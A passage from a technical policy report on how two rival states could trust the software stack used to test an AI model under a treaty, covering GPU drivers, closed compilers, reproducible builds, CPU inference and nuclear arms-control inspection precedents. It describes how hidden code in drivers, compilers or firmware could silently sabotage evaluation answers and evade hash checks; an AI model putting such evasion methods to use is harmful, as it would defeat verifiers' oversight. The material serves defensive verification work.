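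| Tools that measure performance or convert models to other formats | No |
| Run-time compilation | No, if A and B compile in advance or accept a slower test |
| Communication between GPUs | Yes, if the model is too large for one GPU |
| Matrix multiplication, attention and similar operations | Yes |
| Loading the weights and choosing each next word | Yes |

Some of these cuts are easy. PyTorch's setup script has settings that replace several bundled libraries with separately built copies, and one that builds the C++ core as its own package. In a March 2025 message to a Debian mailing list, a developer working on AMD support described turning off the NVIDIA and Intel GPU code with one setting each. Guix already deletes PyTorch's Android folder. Training code is harder to remove because other parts of PyTorch refer to it. Every change A and B make gives their reviewers something new to check,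 so they would do best to start with the existing settings, then remove whole folders, and edit individual files only where the saving is large.

vLLM could shrink too. The test doesn't need support for hundreds of other model designs, or for images if it uses only text. A and B should keep its method of processing many requests together, which makes a large test practical.

They could also write a new inference program. The arithmetic for running a language model is fairly simple, and programmers have written working programs for small models in under a thousand lines of C. Reviewers could read such a program in a few days. But it would be slow, and making it fast on many GPUs would bring back much of the complexity. A test that needs 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output takes just under three hours at 2,000 tokens a second, but more than eleven days at 20 tokens a second.

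A slow program would still be useful for checking a fast one. After the main test, A could pick a few hundred answers at random and check them on an ordinary processor, using a small program or a CPU-only build of PyTorch. The program could calculate how likely the model was to choose each word of the recorded answer, given the question, without generating the answer again. Small differences from the GPU's figures would be normal because of rounding. But if hidden code had replaced a knowledgeable answer with a vague one, many words in the vague answer would probably have very low probabilities.

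This check doesn't depend on NVIDIA's libraries or compiler, and A and B could use software that already builds reproducibly. The check could miss sabotage that affected only a few answers, so A should take more of its sample from the subjects that worry it most. B shouldn't learn which answers A has chosen until the main test is over.

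## GPU drivers, firmware and closed compilers

Below PyTorch and vLLM, the model's calculations pass through software from the GPU's manufacturer. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for most of this software, so outsiders can't check that the two match. AMD publishes the source code for almost everything except its firmware. Huawei now publishes much of the source code for its Ascend chips' software, but apparently not for the compiler that generates their machine code.

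### The path through NVIDIA's software

When vLLM multiplies two tables of numbers, it uses either its own GPU code or one of NVIDIA's mathematical libraries. Both pass the job to the user-space driver, which runs alongside ordinary programs and prepares commands for the GPU. Another part of the driver, the kernel module, runs inside Linux and controls access to the GPU. A small processor on the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP), runs NVIDIA's firmware, which starts and manages the GPU.

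A and B can rebuild the kernel module. NVIDIA published its source in 2022 and now offers open and proprietary versions based on the same code. NVIDIA recommends the open version, which is the only one that works with its GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards. The protected mode that A and B would need for attestation also requires the open version. NVIDIA's installer includes a prebuilt copy, but each state can compile its own with a GCC it has already tested.

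The user-space driver is the same closed binary whichever kernel module A and B choose. Hidden code in that driver could replace a GPU program just before it runs, without changing the hash of PyTorch or vLLM. The user-space driver and the kernel module must come from the same release, so whenever NVIDIA fixes a fault in the closed driver, A and B have to review the open module again.

### How PTX becomes machine code

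The user-space driver also contains a compiler. NVIDIA changes its machine instructions from one GPU generation to the next, so machine code for an H100 won't run on a Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA's main compiler, nvcc, therefore works in two stages. It first translates a GPU program into PTX, the text-based intermediate language that Triton also produces. The PTX line `add.f32 %f3, %f1, %f2;`, for instance, adds two numbers. A second compiler then turns the PTX into machine code for one kind of GPU, either in advance or when the program starts.

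A and B can read the PTX and compare their copies, but the second compiler is closed. NVIDIA supplies it as a separate program called ptxas, as a library, and as part of its driver for use at run time. Companies that write their own GPU compilers depend on it too. According to *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, a post on the software company Modular's forum, Modular's compiler uses either NVIDIA's library or ptxas for the last step.

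A corrupted ptxas could recognise one of vLLM's routines and add instructions that garble some answers. Like the counterfeit Xcode, it wouldn't have to copy itself, because nobody outside NVIDIA can recompile ptxas. If NVIDIA disclosed the source, A could build ptxas with a compiler it had bootstrapped and compare the result with the file NVIDIA ships.

A and B can at least keep the closed compiler from running during the test by compiling every GPU program in advance and setting `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT` to 1 on the test machine. This disables compilation of embedded PTX. NVIDIA warns that any program without suitable machine code will then fail to load, so A and B would find out if they had missed one. However, they would be relying on the closed driver to apply the setting.

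Compiling in advance also gives A finished machine code to examine. A's experts could check, instruction by instruction, that the most important routines do what the PTX describes. They should use their own disassembler, since NVIDIA's might omit any extra instructions. This would be slow, because NVIDIA publishes little about how its instructions work, but a few routines are much easier to check than a whole compiler.

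The two states may have trouble getting matching files even if they use the same copy of nvcc. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a programmer compiled a four-line file repeatedly with version 12.6 and got a different hash each time. The compiler had put a changing number into the name of a variable in an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that keeps names private to one file. Without the namespace, the hashes matched. The programmer reported the bug to NVIDIA, but five of their other bug reports had gone unanswered for over two years. nvcc now has an option, `--frandom-seed`, that replaces the random numbers in such names with a chosen value. It looks like the right remedy, but A and B would have to test it on the real software.

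In December 2025, NVIDIA published the source of CUDA Tile IR, a newer intermediate language for programs that process data in blocks (Dataconomy, 2025). This doesn't remove A's problem, because another closed program, tileiras, still produces the machine code.

### Mathematical libraries and signed firmware

NVIDIA's best-known mathematical libraries, cuBLAS and cuDNN, are closed-source. A and B could replace many of these libraries' functions with CUTLASS, a collection of C++ building blocks for fast GPU routines, though the replacements might run more slowly. NVIDIA lists CUTLASS among its open projects, along with NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. The states could review and rebuild both, but they would still need ptxas to compile them.

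The GSP firmware is closed and signed by NVIDIA. The driver loads it from an ordinary file when the machine starts, so A and B can easily check that they have the same file. The GPU checks the signature before running the firmware, so it would reject any version that A had changed.

Rebuilding signed firmware is useful even if only NVIDIA can sign it. If NVIDIA gave A the source and the build instructions, A could build the firmware and compare it with NVIDIA's official file, leaving out the signature. If the two were identical, NVIDIA's signature would also be valid for A's build, because the signature covers exactly those bytes. A could then run the official file knowing that it came from the reviewed source. The signature would only prevent A and B from running firmware that differs from NVIDIA's, such as a version with a bug fixed or an unnecessary feature removed.

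The comparison fails if the manufacturer encrypts the firmware and won't decrypt it for the inspectors. It also doesn't cover the signature-checking code, which is permanently stored in the chip.

NVIDIA's signature on firmware offers a rival little assurance, because a government that can give NVIDIA secret orders could have the company sign malicious firmware or certify a false attestation key.

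This was the position for NVIDIA in 2026:

| Part | Is the source public? | Can outsiders rebuild it? | Could the result match? | Could DDC apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel module | Yes, since 2022 | Yes | Probably, but no comparison seems to be public | Yes, to the C compiler that builds it |
| User-space driver | No | No | Only if NVIDIA disclosed the source | Only with the source |
| PTX compiler | No | No | Only if NVIDIA disclosed the source | Only with the source |
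| cuBLAS and cuDNN | No | No | Only if NVIDIA disclosed the source | Only with the source |
| CUTLASS and NCCL | Yes | Yes, using NVIDIA's compiler | Probably, with a fixed seed | Not to the PTX compiler they need |
| GSP firmware | No | No | Yes, apart from the signature, if NVIDIA disclosed the source | Only with the source |

### Open drivers for NVIDIA's GPUs

Linux developers have written other drivers for NVIDIA's chips. Nouveau is the established open kernel driver, and Nova is its planned successor for GPUs with a GSP. NVK is an open user-space driver for Vulkan, a standard interface for sending work to GPUs from different manufacturers. Programs such as llama.cpp can run language models through Vulkan, so these drivers can handle some AI work.

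The open-source drivers Nouveau and NVK can't run the evaluation software as it stands. vLLM and PyTorch normally need CUDA to use NVIDIA's GPUs, and a reply on behalf of NVIDIA in *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* confirms that the company's closed user-space software, which includes CUDA, can't currently run on Nouveau. NVIDIA provides some documentation and patches for Nouveau and NVK, but the reply describes this help as "pretty modest".

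Nova is further behind. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference in late 2025, it had grown from 387 lines in May to more than 10,000 and could start the GSP on two older generations of GPU. Support for computing and graphics was still to come. *gpu* (Hubbard, 2026), a set of 31 proposed changes from an NVIDIA engineer, was the ninth attempt to add support for Blackwell and for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nouveau already supports both, according to *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*, a Phoronix report shared by LinuxBot.

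NVK may still be useful to A because it has its own compiler for NVIDIA's machine code, so A could run a model on an NVIDIA GPU without ptxas or the closed user-space driver. The speed might be acceptable. A daily.dev summary of Phoronix's coverage describes machine learning through Vulkan as approaching CUDA's performance in 2025, although that result may have come from NVIDIA's own Vulkan driver. Nobody seems to have shown a frontier-sized model running on NVK. On recent GPUs, the open drivers also load NVIDIA's signed firmware.

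### AMD

AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux. The rest of its GPU software, ROCm, includes a user-space driver, mathematical libraries and a compiler, nearly all with public source. The compiler is a version of LLVM that turns GPU programs directly into machine code, and AMD publishes descriptions of the machine instructions. A and B would therefore not need a closed program like ptxas to compile their GPU code.

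A GPU compiler is an ordinary program that runs on a CPU, so diverse double-compiling works on it in the usual way. GCC can compile LLVM, so A could use a bootstrapped GCC as the second compiler. If B's copy passed the test, A could trust it to make GPU code for PyTorch and the libraries. No one appears to have published such a test.

ROCm would still take a lot of work. Elsing had to patch it to build PyTorch for a single type of GPU. A and B would also have to search the source packages for precompiled machine code, which they couldn't review. AMD's firmware remains mostly closed, and AMD also signs it.

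B's model can run on other hardware even if B developed it on NVIDIA chips, because the weights are only numbers. So the two states could buy a few AMD servers just for the test. An AMD MI300X has 192 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold a model of about 1.5 terabytes. B would have to adapt any code written for NVIDIA, and A might worry that the adapted model performed worse. They could check by running harmless questions on both kinds of hardware and comparing the scores.

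### What Huawei has released

CANN is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. The Huawei executive Eric Xu promised to "open interfaces for the compiler and virtual instruction set" and to publish the other software in full, as quoted in The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Huawei had announced a full open-source release. Xu's promise was narrower, because an open interface lets programmers use a compiler without letting them see its source.

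In December 2025 Huawei first published CANN's *driver* (2025), which contains source code for managing the chips, sharing memory and communicating between the computer and the chip. It released CANN's *PTO Tile Lib* (2025) the same month, which implements a virtual instruction set that plays a role similar to PTX. According to Zhang's *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* (2026), Huawei had opened more than 50 code repositories and more than 800 operators (ready-made calculations such as multiplying matrices) by May 2026.

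That article describes CANN as fully open, and GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) had reported the same in February. Huawei's own engineers were more cautious. Tarasov, Trachino and colleagues (2026), in *HIVM*, a presentation from April, described the path from PyTorch to the chip:

1. PyTorch passes the work to Triton-Ascend, Huawei's version of the Triton compiler.
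2. Triton-Ascend translates it for AscendNPU-IR, which rearranges it to suit the chip.
3. BiSheng, the last compiler, turns the result into machine code.

The source of the first two compilers is public, but Tarasov and colleagues listed BiSheng, the last stage, as "Not yet open-sourced" and available only as a binary. Huawei still doesn't seem to have released its source, although Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026) could give the impression that it has, because it describes AscendNPU IR as the foundation of BiSheng. An inspecting party would therefore face much the same problem with Ascend as with ptxas, except that the closed compiler would belong to a Chinese company.

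The licence is also unusually restrictive for software that Huawei calls open. Under the *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0*, people may use the software only to develop programs for systems with Huawei's chips or software. The permission is revocable, and Huawei can end it if the user sues anyone for infringing a patent or copyright through the software. Parts of the driver instead have a standard open-source licence. A and B should get Huawei's written permission to rebuild and compare the software, including a commitment not to withdraw it during a dispute.

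| Software | Is the source public? | Can outsiders rebuild it? | Could the result match? | Could DDC apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD drivers and libraries | Nearly all | Yes | Probably, but no full comparison seems to be public | Yes, to the compilers that build them |
| AMD compiler | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, with GCC as the second compiler |
| AMD firmware | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, apart from signatures, if AMD disclosed the source | Only with the source |
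| Huawei driver and libraries | Much of it | In part | Unknown | Not to BiSheng, which makes the chip's code |
| Triton-Ascend and AscendNPU-IR | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| BiSheng's last stage | No, as of April 2026 | No | Only if Huawei disclosed the source | Only with the source |
| Huawei firmware | Apparently not | No | Only if Huawei disclosed the source | Only with the source |

### Asking manufacturers to publish everything

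The simplest solution would be for the manufacturers to publish the remaining source code. A and B could then rebuild everything at home, and other countries could check it too. Publishing the code wouldn't slow the test down, because the same software would run on the same GPUs.

NVIDIA has reasons to refuse. Its compilers and libraries reflect years of work on getting the most out of its chips, and competitors would read them closely. The code may also include parts that NVIDIA has licensed from other companies and has no right to publish. NVIDIA might also find it harder to change its machine code if outsiders built their own tools around it. According to the nvcc manual, NVIDIA can't keep machine code compatible between generations without giving up opportunities to improve its GPUs.

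These reasons are valid but not decisive, since AMD publishes its compiler and instruction sets and still changes its chips. Commercial position probably explains much of the difference. NVIDIA already has the programmers who use CUDA, while AMD and Huawei need to attract them, and opening their software helps.

NVIDIA could also publish its source code without giving up control over how it is used. Like Huawei, it could allow people to use the code only with its own chips. A and B would need only permission to read the code, build it and compare the results. NVIDIA could also publish its firmware but keep the signing key, and so still decide what its GPUs run.

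### Showing the source only to inspectors

A manufacturer that won't publish its source code could show it to both states under supervision. Microsoft began letting approved governments examine the source code of Windows in 2003, and both Russia and China joined that year. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, lets visitors to its "transparency centres" read its source code, rebuild the software and compare the result with the public version. Companies will therefore relax their secrecy about source code when they want a government's business. NVIDIA has a similar incentive, because China's internet regulator summoned it in July 2025 to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, though NVIDIA denied that the chip had any.

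Since 2010, a centre in England, funded by Huawei and overseen by a board that includes British officials, has examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment. In 2019 the board reported that nobody could be confident this was precisely the code Huawei had used to build the binaries in British networks, because flaws in Huawei's build process had prevented the reviewers from reproducing those binaries reliably. Nine years of reading the source had not settled whether it matched the binaries, so A and B should insist on rebuilding the software.

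NVIDIA could bring the source for ptxas to a guarded room with no network connection. Each state would bring its own computer and a bootstrapped compiler, build ptxas, and compare its hash with that of the official file. The reviewers could take the hashes home, but the computers' storage would stay behind. If NVIDIA showed them a harmless version of the source instead of the real one, the hashes wouldn't match.

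Reviewing the source code would take much longer than building it, because a compiler like ptxas could easily have hundreds of thousands of lines. The reviewers would also learn things that might help their own country's chip industry or reveal security flaws to exploit. NVIDIA could reduce the first risk by excluding chip designers, but the remaining reviewers would understand less of the code. Security flaws are a greater risk in firmware, because they might affect every customer's GPUs. NVIDIA would want to fix any flaws the reviewers found, but the reviewers might not report them all.

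An exchange might make this more acceptable. The United States could arrange access to ptxas and the GSP firmware in return for access to BiSheng and Ascend's firmware. Each side would then have something to lose if it misused what it saw. Starting with the last compiler alone would be sensible, since A and B could compile the test in advance and would not need to review a new version until they changed the software.

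Disclosure doesn't guarantee trust, however. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, largely because the Russian government could pressure the company. A rebuild can show that today's binary matches its source, but not that the next update will, so A and B would have to rebuild every update.

### Running the test on CPUs

A and B could also run the model on a CPU instead of a GPU, using Linux, a small inference program and a bootstrapped compiler, all of which both states can rebuild. They wouldn't need CUDA, ROCm or CANN, or any manufacturer's permission to see secret code.

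Running a model on CPUs is slower than on GPUs because the computer has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each new token. Eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs can together read about 38 terabytes a second, whereas a server with two AMD CPUs from 2023 can read less than one. Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, reported in January 2025 that such a server, which cost about $6,000, produced six to eight tokens a second with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights.

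At seven tokens a second, one server would take 33 days to run a test that needs 20 million tokens. Most test questions are independent, so A and B can divide them among many machines. A hundred servers would take about eight hours and cost $600,000 at Carrigan's price. Memory has become more expensive since then, and a frontier model may need several times as much computing, but even ten times that sum is small for a state.

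Some tests are harder to split across servers. An agent has to finish one step before it starts the next, so a task with 200,000 tokens of output would take about eight hours however many servers the states owned. CPUs are also particularly slow at reading long prompts, and agents read a lot of text. A test of how well a model breaks into computers over several days of continuous work might be impractical.

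The states may need to run only the decisive parts on CPUs. Choosing the questions and scoring the answers needs little computing unless another large model does the grading. The states could run the broad test on GPUs and use CPUs only for the most dangerous subjects. For example, 500 virology questions with 2,000 tokens of output each come to a million tokens, which ten CPU servers could produce in about four hours. Any code B hid in a GPU driver couldn't affect those answers.

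CPUs also have closed firmware and makers that answer to governments. But A and B have more choice with CPUs, because they could use ones from several countries and compare the results. They could also write the inference program so that every correctly working processor gives exactly the same result, by fixing the order of additions and using only operations that the common standard for computer arithmetic defines exactly. The program would run slower, but a difference of even one digit would then be enough reason to investigate.

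## How nuclear arms control tried to establish trust in inspection software

American weapons laboratories were working on A and B's problem long before anyone proposed AI treaties. When inspectors measure a nuclear warhead to confirm that it is genuine, they need to know that the equipment gives true results, and the host needs to know that the equipment won't reveal the weapon's design. In 2001 one laboratory wanted inspectors to rebuild the software and get an exact match. But inspectors have never used such software under a treaty, and some researchers have since abandoned modern chips for much simpler electronics.

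### Authentication and certification

In nuclear arms control, authentication is how the inspecting party gains confidence that the equipment's reports are true. (In computer security, the word usually means checking who a user is.) Certification is how the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use near its weapons and reveals no secrets. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes both as checking that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

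Both sides therefore want to check the same software. In another Sandia paper, *Verification of Operating Software for Cooperative Monitoring Applications*, Tolk and Rembold write that the inspecting party must be sure nobody has altered the software to give misleading results. The host may want to confirm that the software is still the version it inspected, so that the software collects only permitted data.

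A state can tamper with equipment that it has to itself, so Brotz counts a device as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it. If the host buys a commercial detector and keeps it ready for the inspectors, they have to treat it as supplied by the host. If the inspectors bring a detector instead, the host will want to examine it, which can undo the inspectors' own checks. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call this examination a prime opportunity for tampering.

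As with B's servers, random selection is a partial remedy, because inspectors can pick one device at random to use and another to take apart. Tolk (2007) points out in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that inspectors have to do this before a device measures anything sensitive, because afterwards it may contain secrets and the host won't let it leave. Benz and Tolk (2018) propose in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that the equipment be divided into modules, so that one party can supply a part that the other still trusts. They add that programmable parts make all of this harder.

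### What inspectors used under New START

The New START treaty limited the deployed nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. Its inspectors used simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. They took no measurements to check whether warheads were genuine.

According to Vavrek and colleagues' summary of New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a building the host controlled.

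These rules provided a good deal of certification for the host but little authentication for the inspectors. The inspectors mostly checked that the counter responded to a radioactive test source, and did little or no testing for software tampering. A counter that passed could still have contained code that made it ignore neutrons at a chosen moment.

The two governments had long experience with this kind of radiation detector. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia designed the first version in the late 1980s for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and that the parties later approved it for START and New START. American inspectors first used a newer version in Russia shortly before February 2018, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018). Before first using its radiation equipment under START, the inspecting party had to give the other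 side one of each item to buy or examine. An equipment list from the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission includes a measuring tape, two battery-powered lights and three programmable calculators.

A and B could copy the 30-day period, which leaves enough time to rebuild software and investigate a mismatch. Eight hours might be enough to examine a neutron counter but is unlikely to be enough for a server with eight GPUs. They should also let the inspecting party do its own examination after the host has stored the equipment.

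### Software rules for measuring warheads

The radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals secrets about its design. The usual proposal is therefore an information barrier, a device that analyses the measurements internally and shows inspectors only a pass or fail light. As *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out, this shifts the problem of verification from the warhead to the device's software and electronics.

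Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set out the most detailed rules for that software in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (2001). They were writing about a planned store at Mayak for plutonium from Russian weapons. Russia was to build the measuring equipment, and American inspectors would have to rely on it.

The main worry was a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment give false results when it receives a signal. The signal could be a radio transmission, the weight of a canister, its bar code, or the time between two presses of a button. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal such a switch unless the testers happened to produce the right signal.

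Geelhood and colleagues therefore wanted the host to hand over the complete source code, the binaries, the build instructions, and copies of every compiler and library. The inspectors would build the software themselves and require an exact match with both the binary they had received and the one installed in the equipment. Geelhood and colleagues were describing what is now called a reproducible build, 12 years before Tor's developers announced theirs.

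The guidelines give a good argument for this rule. A design document can leave out a hidden feature, but source code that rebuilds into the installed binary has to include it. (A corrupted compiler is the exception.)

The software also had to be as small as possible:

- It should preferably run without an operating system. Windows was far too complex, and its source wasn't available.
- It should contain no unused code or variables, avoid large libraries and never modify itself.
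- It should sit in memory chips that nobody can rewrite, and run directly from them.

To check the installed software, inspectors could remove a randomly chosen memory chip and compare its contents with a trusted reference copy. On site, they could also give the equipment data of their choice and have it calculate a hash that depended on the data and the software. Corrupted software could still pass this second check by hashing a clean copy of the program, but another rule made this harder by requiring designers to eliminate unused memory.

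A and B could adopt the rebuild and the unchangeable storage from the guidelines, but they can't follow the rest closely, because the guidelines were written for a program that analysed some radiation measurements and switched on a light. PyTorch needs an operating system and large libraries, and vLLM by default compiles new code while it runs.

Sandia's 2019 framework extends the checks to the whole development process. The parties first agree on a list of permitted functions. They then compare each stage with the one before it, such as the design with the list, the source code with the design, and the binary with the source code. Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons, in which every bit must match a trusted copy, from functional comparisons, in which experts analyse whether two different things do the same job. Functional comparisons leave more room for doubt, and he writes that many of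 the tools they need were still under research or didn't exist.

He puts the comparison of a binary with its source in the functional group, because the result varies with the compiler and its settings. The 2001 guidelines had avoided this problem by fixing both the compiler and the settings.

Brotz also proposes a way to measure how well functional comparisons work. One organisation secretly alters some copies of a design, and another tries to identify the altered copies. A and B could each plant a few backdoors in a practice version of the evaluation software before relying on their reviewers to find real ones.

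### Whether the laboratories dealt with the compiler

The 2001 guidelines covered the compiler, but not thoroughly enough to stop a trusting-trust attack. They preferred open-source compilers and allowed only one for each programming language. A commercial compiler was acceptable if both sides could agree on a way to confirm that it wasn't corrupt, such as buying copies anonymously and comparing them byte for byte. Tolk also recommended buying hardware and software, including compilers, anonymously.

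Buying anonymously protects against an attacker who alters the copy meant for a particular customer, but not against one who has corrupted every copy on sale. An exact rebuild with the host's compiler wouldn't reveal that corruption either. Neither document proposes checking one compiler with another, although Spencer had suggested it in 1998.

Two other rules from 2001 would have helped. The software wasn't supposed to depend on a particular compiler, so inspectors could have built it with an unrelated one and looked for differences in behaviour. The compiler also had to be able to list the machine instructions it produced, preferably beside the source lines they came from. A corrupted compiler could falsify this list, but inspectors with their own disassembler could compare it with the binary. This comparison would be feasible for a program small enough to run without an operating system,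 but would take far too long for PyTorch.

Brotz's framework mentions the compiler only as a reason binaries differ, not as a possible source of hidden code. Vavrek and colleagues name this risk, the trusting-trust attack. They say inspectors should have the source, binaries and compiler, and that checking these is necessary but not sufficient.

### Analysing the binary with ROSE

The laboratories also developed ways to look for hidden code without relying on the build. *Using Rose and Compass for Authentication* (White, 2009) describes one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. ROSE is a set of tools for analysing programs, originally meant to speed up scientific software. Compass, a part of ROSE, is a collection of automatic checks for bad programming practices.

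Reviewers can use slicing to find every part of a program that can affect a chosen value. In an information barrier, they could start from the instruction that switches on the pass light and work backwards. If the result depended on the time of day, they would want to know why. A and B could work backwards from the tally of dangerous answers in the same way.

By 2009, ROSE could also analyse binaries for three common families of processors, and its developers had demonstrated it on binaries with 4.5 million instructions. Compass had more than 150 checks, but only about ten worked on binaries, where they were harder to write. When the developers compared source and binary checks for the same bad practices, each kind found most of the problems but missed some that the other found.

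Automatic checks are better at finding carelessness than sabotage. One of Compass's checks looks for lists of cases with no instruction for when none of them applies, but code with a hidden switch could pass every check of this kind. White also found it easy to write checks that were naive and incomplete.

He preferred C to C++ because C programs are easier to authenticate. A colleague told him that anyone who wanted to hide vote-rigging code in a voting machine should write it in C++. Most of PyTorch is written in C++, so A and B would have to work with C++ despite his warning.

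### Fuzz testing for tampering

In fuzz testing, testers feed a system many random inputs and look for unexpected responses. Vavrek and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory or the University of Wisconsin–Madison, adapted this to detect tampering with radiation detectors:

1. Before the host gets access, the inspectors measure a radioactive source many times, changing the detector's settings at random each time. They keep the list of settings secret.
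2. The host examines the equipment, and both sides use it for the inspection.
3. The inspectors take it back, repeat the measurements with the same settings and compare the results.

This tests the detector, its firmware, libraries and analysis program together. Checking hashes might miss a change in one of them. In the demonstration, the attack replaced functions of numpy, a common Python library, while the program was running. The measuring program's files did not change, so their hashes would have matched.

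Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest detector never gives exactly the same result twice. The detector sorted gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. If a and b are the counts in one channel before and after the host had access, the researchers calculated:

difference = average over all channels of (a − b)² / (a + b)

A value near 1 is what chance alone would produce, and a much larger one suggests that something has changed.

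They tried two attacks, with 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. In one, hidden code duplicated 10% of the gamma rays between 2 and 3 p.m., so that the host could secretly remove a tenth of a weapon's material before an inspection during that hour. The researchers varied the computer's clock between 1 and 4 p.m., which triggered the code in about a third of the measurements. The difference exceeded 2, their alarm threshold, in 38 of the 100 measurements, and in none when nobody had tampered with the detector.

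In the other attack, hidden code compared the total count with an expected number, then added or deleted gamma rays to bring the total closer to that number. The attack raised the alarm in 70 of 100 measurements. The researchers had doubled the threshold to 4, probably because conditions around the detector had changed more between the two runs. Even so, the first measurement on the untampered detector looked suspicious, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

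These are good results against attacks whose triggers the researchers included in the test. They acknowledge that they would have missed code that activated only when it detected uranium or plutonium, because their test source was caesium. They also expect fuzz testing to be less useful for information barriers, which have very few outputs.

A follow-up paper, *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026), compares a detector with a different one that has never left the inspectors' laboratory. This lets inspectors add new tests later, even without earlier measurements to compare. Tests with three detectors from two manufacturers revealed an attack that duplicated half of the gamma rays on Sundays.

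However, ordinary differences between detectors already gave values of about 3 to 15, so a fixed threshold no longer worked. The attack became visible only when the researchers plotted the values against one setting. They didn't test whether a smaller manipulation, such as the 10% in the earlier study, would still be visible.

A could run a similar test by giving a public model the same questions on B's server and on its own, then comparing the answers. This might reveal crude tampering, but hidden code could activate only when it recognises B's secret model, just as hidden code in a detector might stay inactive during a test with caesium.

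Random inputs are also very unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. The backdoor that Karger and Schell planted in Multics needed a 72-bit password. Someone who tried a million random passwords a second for a thousand years would have about one chance in 150,000 of finding it. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* describes a more promising approach that tracks the parts of a binary each input reaches. Testers could then examine the parts that no input reached. But the papers listed for the project are about detectors, so the project has yet to show how well this approach works.

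### Vintage processors and circuits without software

All these methods assume that the processor carries out its instructions faithfully, but a modern chip is too complex for inspectors to confirm this. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note that an information barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, which are too small for X-ray imaging to show.

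*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from 1975. The processor's designers couldn't have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to add a suitable backdoor. A compiler much older than the software it tests has the same advantage. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had put a new chip into an old case. The device stores secret measurements on punched cards, which are easier to guard and destroy than computer memory.

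Kowitt and colleagues, at MIT and Pacific Northwest, removed the processor and software. They send neutrons through an object and measure when they arrive. Slower neutrons arrive later, and different kinds of uranium absorb neutrons of different speeds. Their circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within time windows the parties agreed on, and shows the total on a row of lights. It has about 500 common parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 carry the raw signal.

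In a test, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real weapon component, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. The researchers don't claim a complete solution. Someone could still substitute a part at the factory or during shipping, and the detector, its power supply and its cables would also need checking.

None of these devices has got beyond the laboratory. Glaser wrote in 2018 that almost 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted system for confirming that warheads were genuine. Technical problems are only part of the reason. The two governments also preferred to count missiles and bombers, which they could do without revealing how their warheads worked.

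A and B can't simplify their test this far. A 6502 can do perhaps 10,000 small multiplications a second, while DeepSeek R1 needs about 37 billion for each token. Even with enough memory, a 6502 would take about six weeks to produce one token. But it could count the dangerous answers, and both states could examine every part of the counting device.

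## A joint build by two states, premise by premise

A and B can't shrink their test to a circuit that inspectors can examine part by part, so they need another way to trust a large binary. Each could build it at home, and they could then compare the results. No two rivals seem to have done this, and the procedure described here combines parts that others have used separately. The nearest working model is Bitcoin Core, the program that most computers in the Bitcoin network run.

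### How Bitcoin Core's builders work

A hidden change in Bitcoin Core could let an attacker steal users' money, so its developers don't want anyone to have to trust the person who compiled it. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*, several people build each release separately with Guix, which gives them all the same compiler and libraries. Each builder signs and publishes a list of the resulting hashes. Anyone can take part, including people who have never contributed code. The article gives the number of builders only as "dozens".

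The Windows and Mac versions of Bitcoin Core need a developer's signature inside the file, and builders without the signing key can't make one. The builders therefore work in two stages. They first compile the software and list the hashes of the unsigned files. The holders of the signing keys then make signatures for those files and send them to the builders, who attach them and list the hashes of the signed files.

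Users decide which builders to trust by choosing whose keys to accept. Bitcoin Core's script for checking a download looks for several signatures on the list of hashes.

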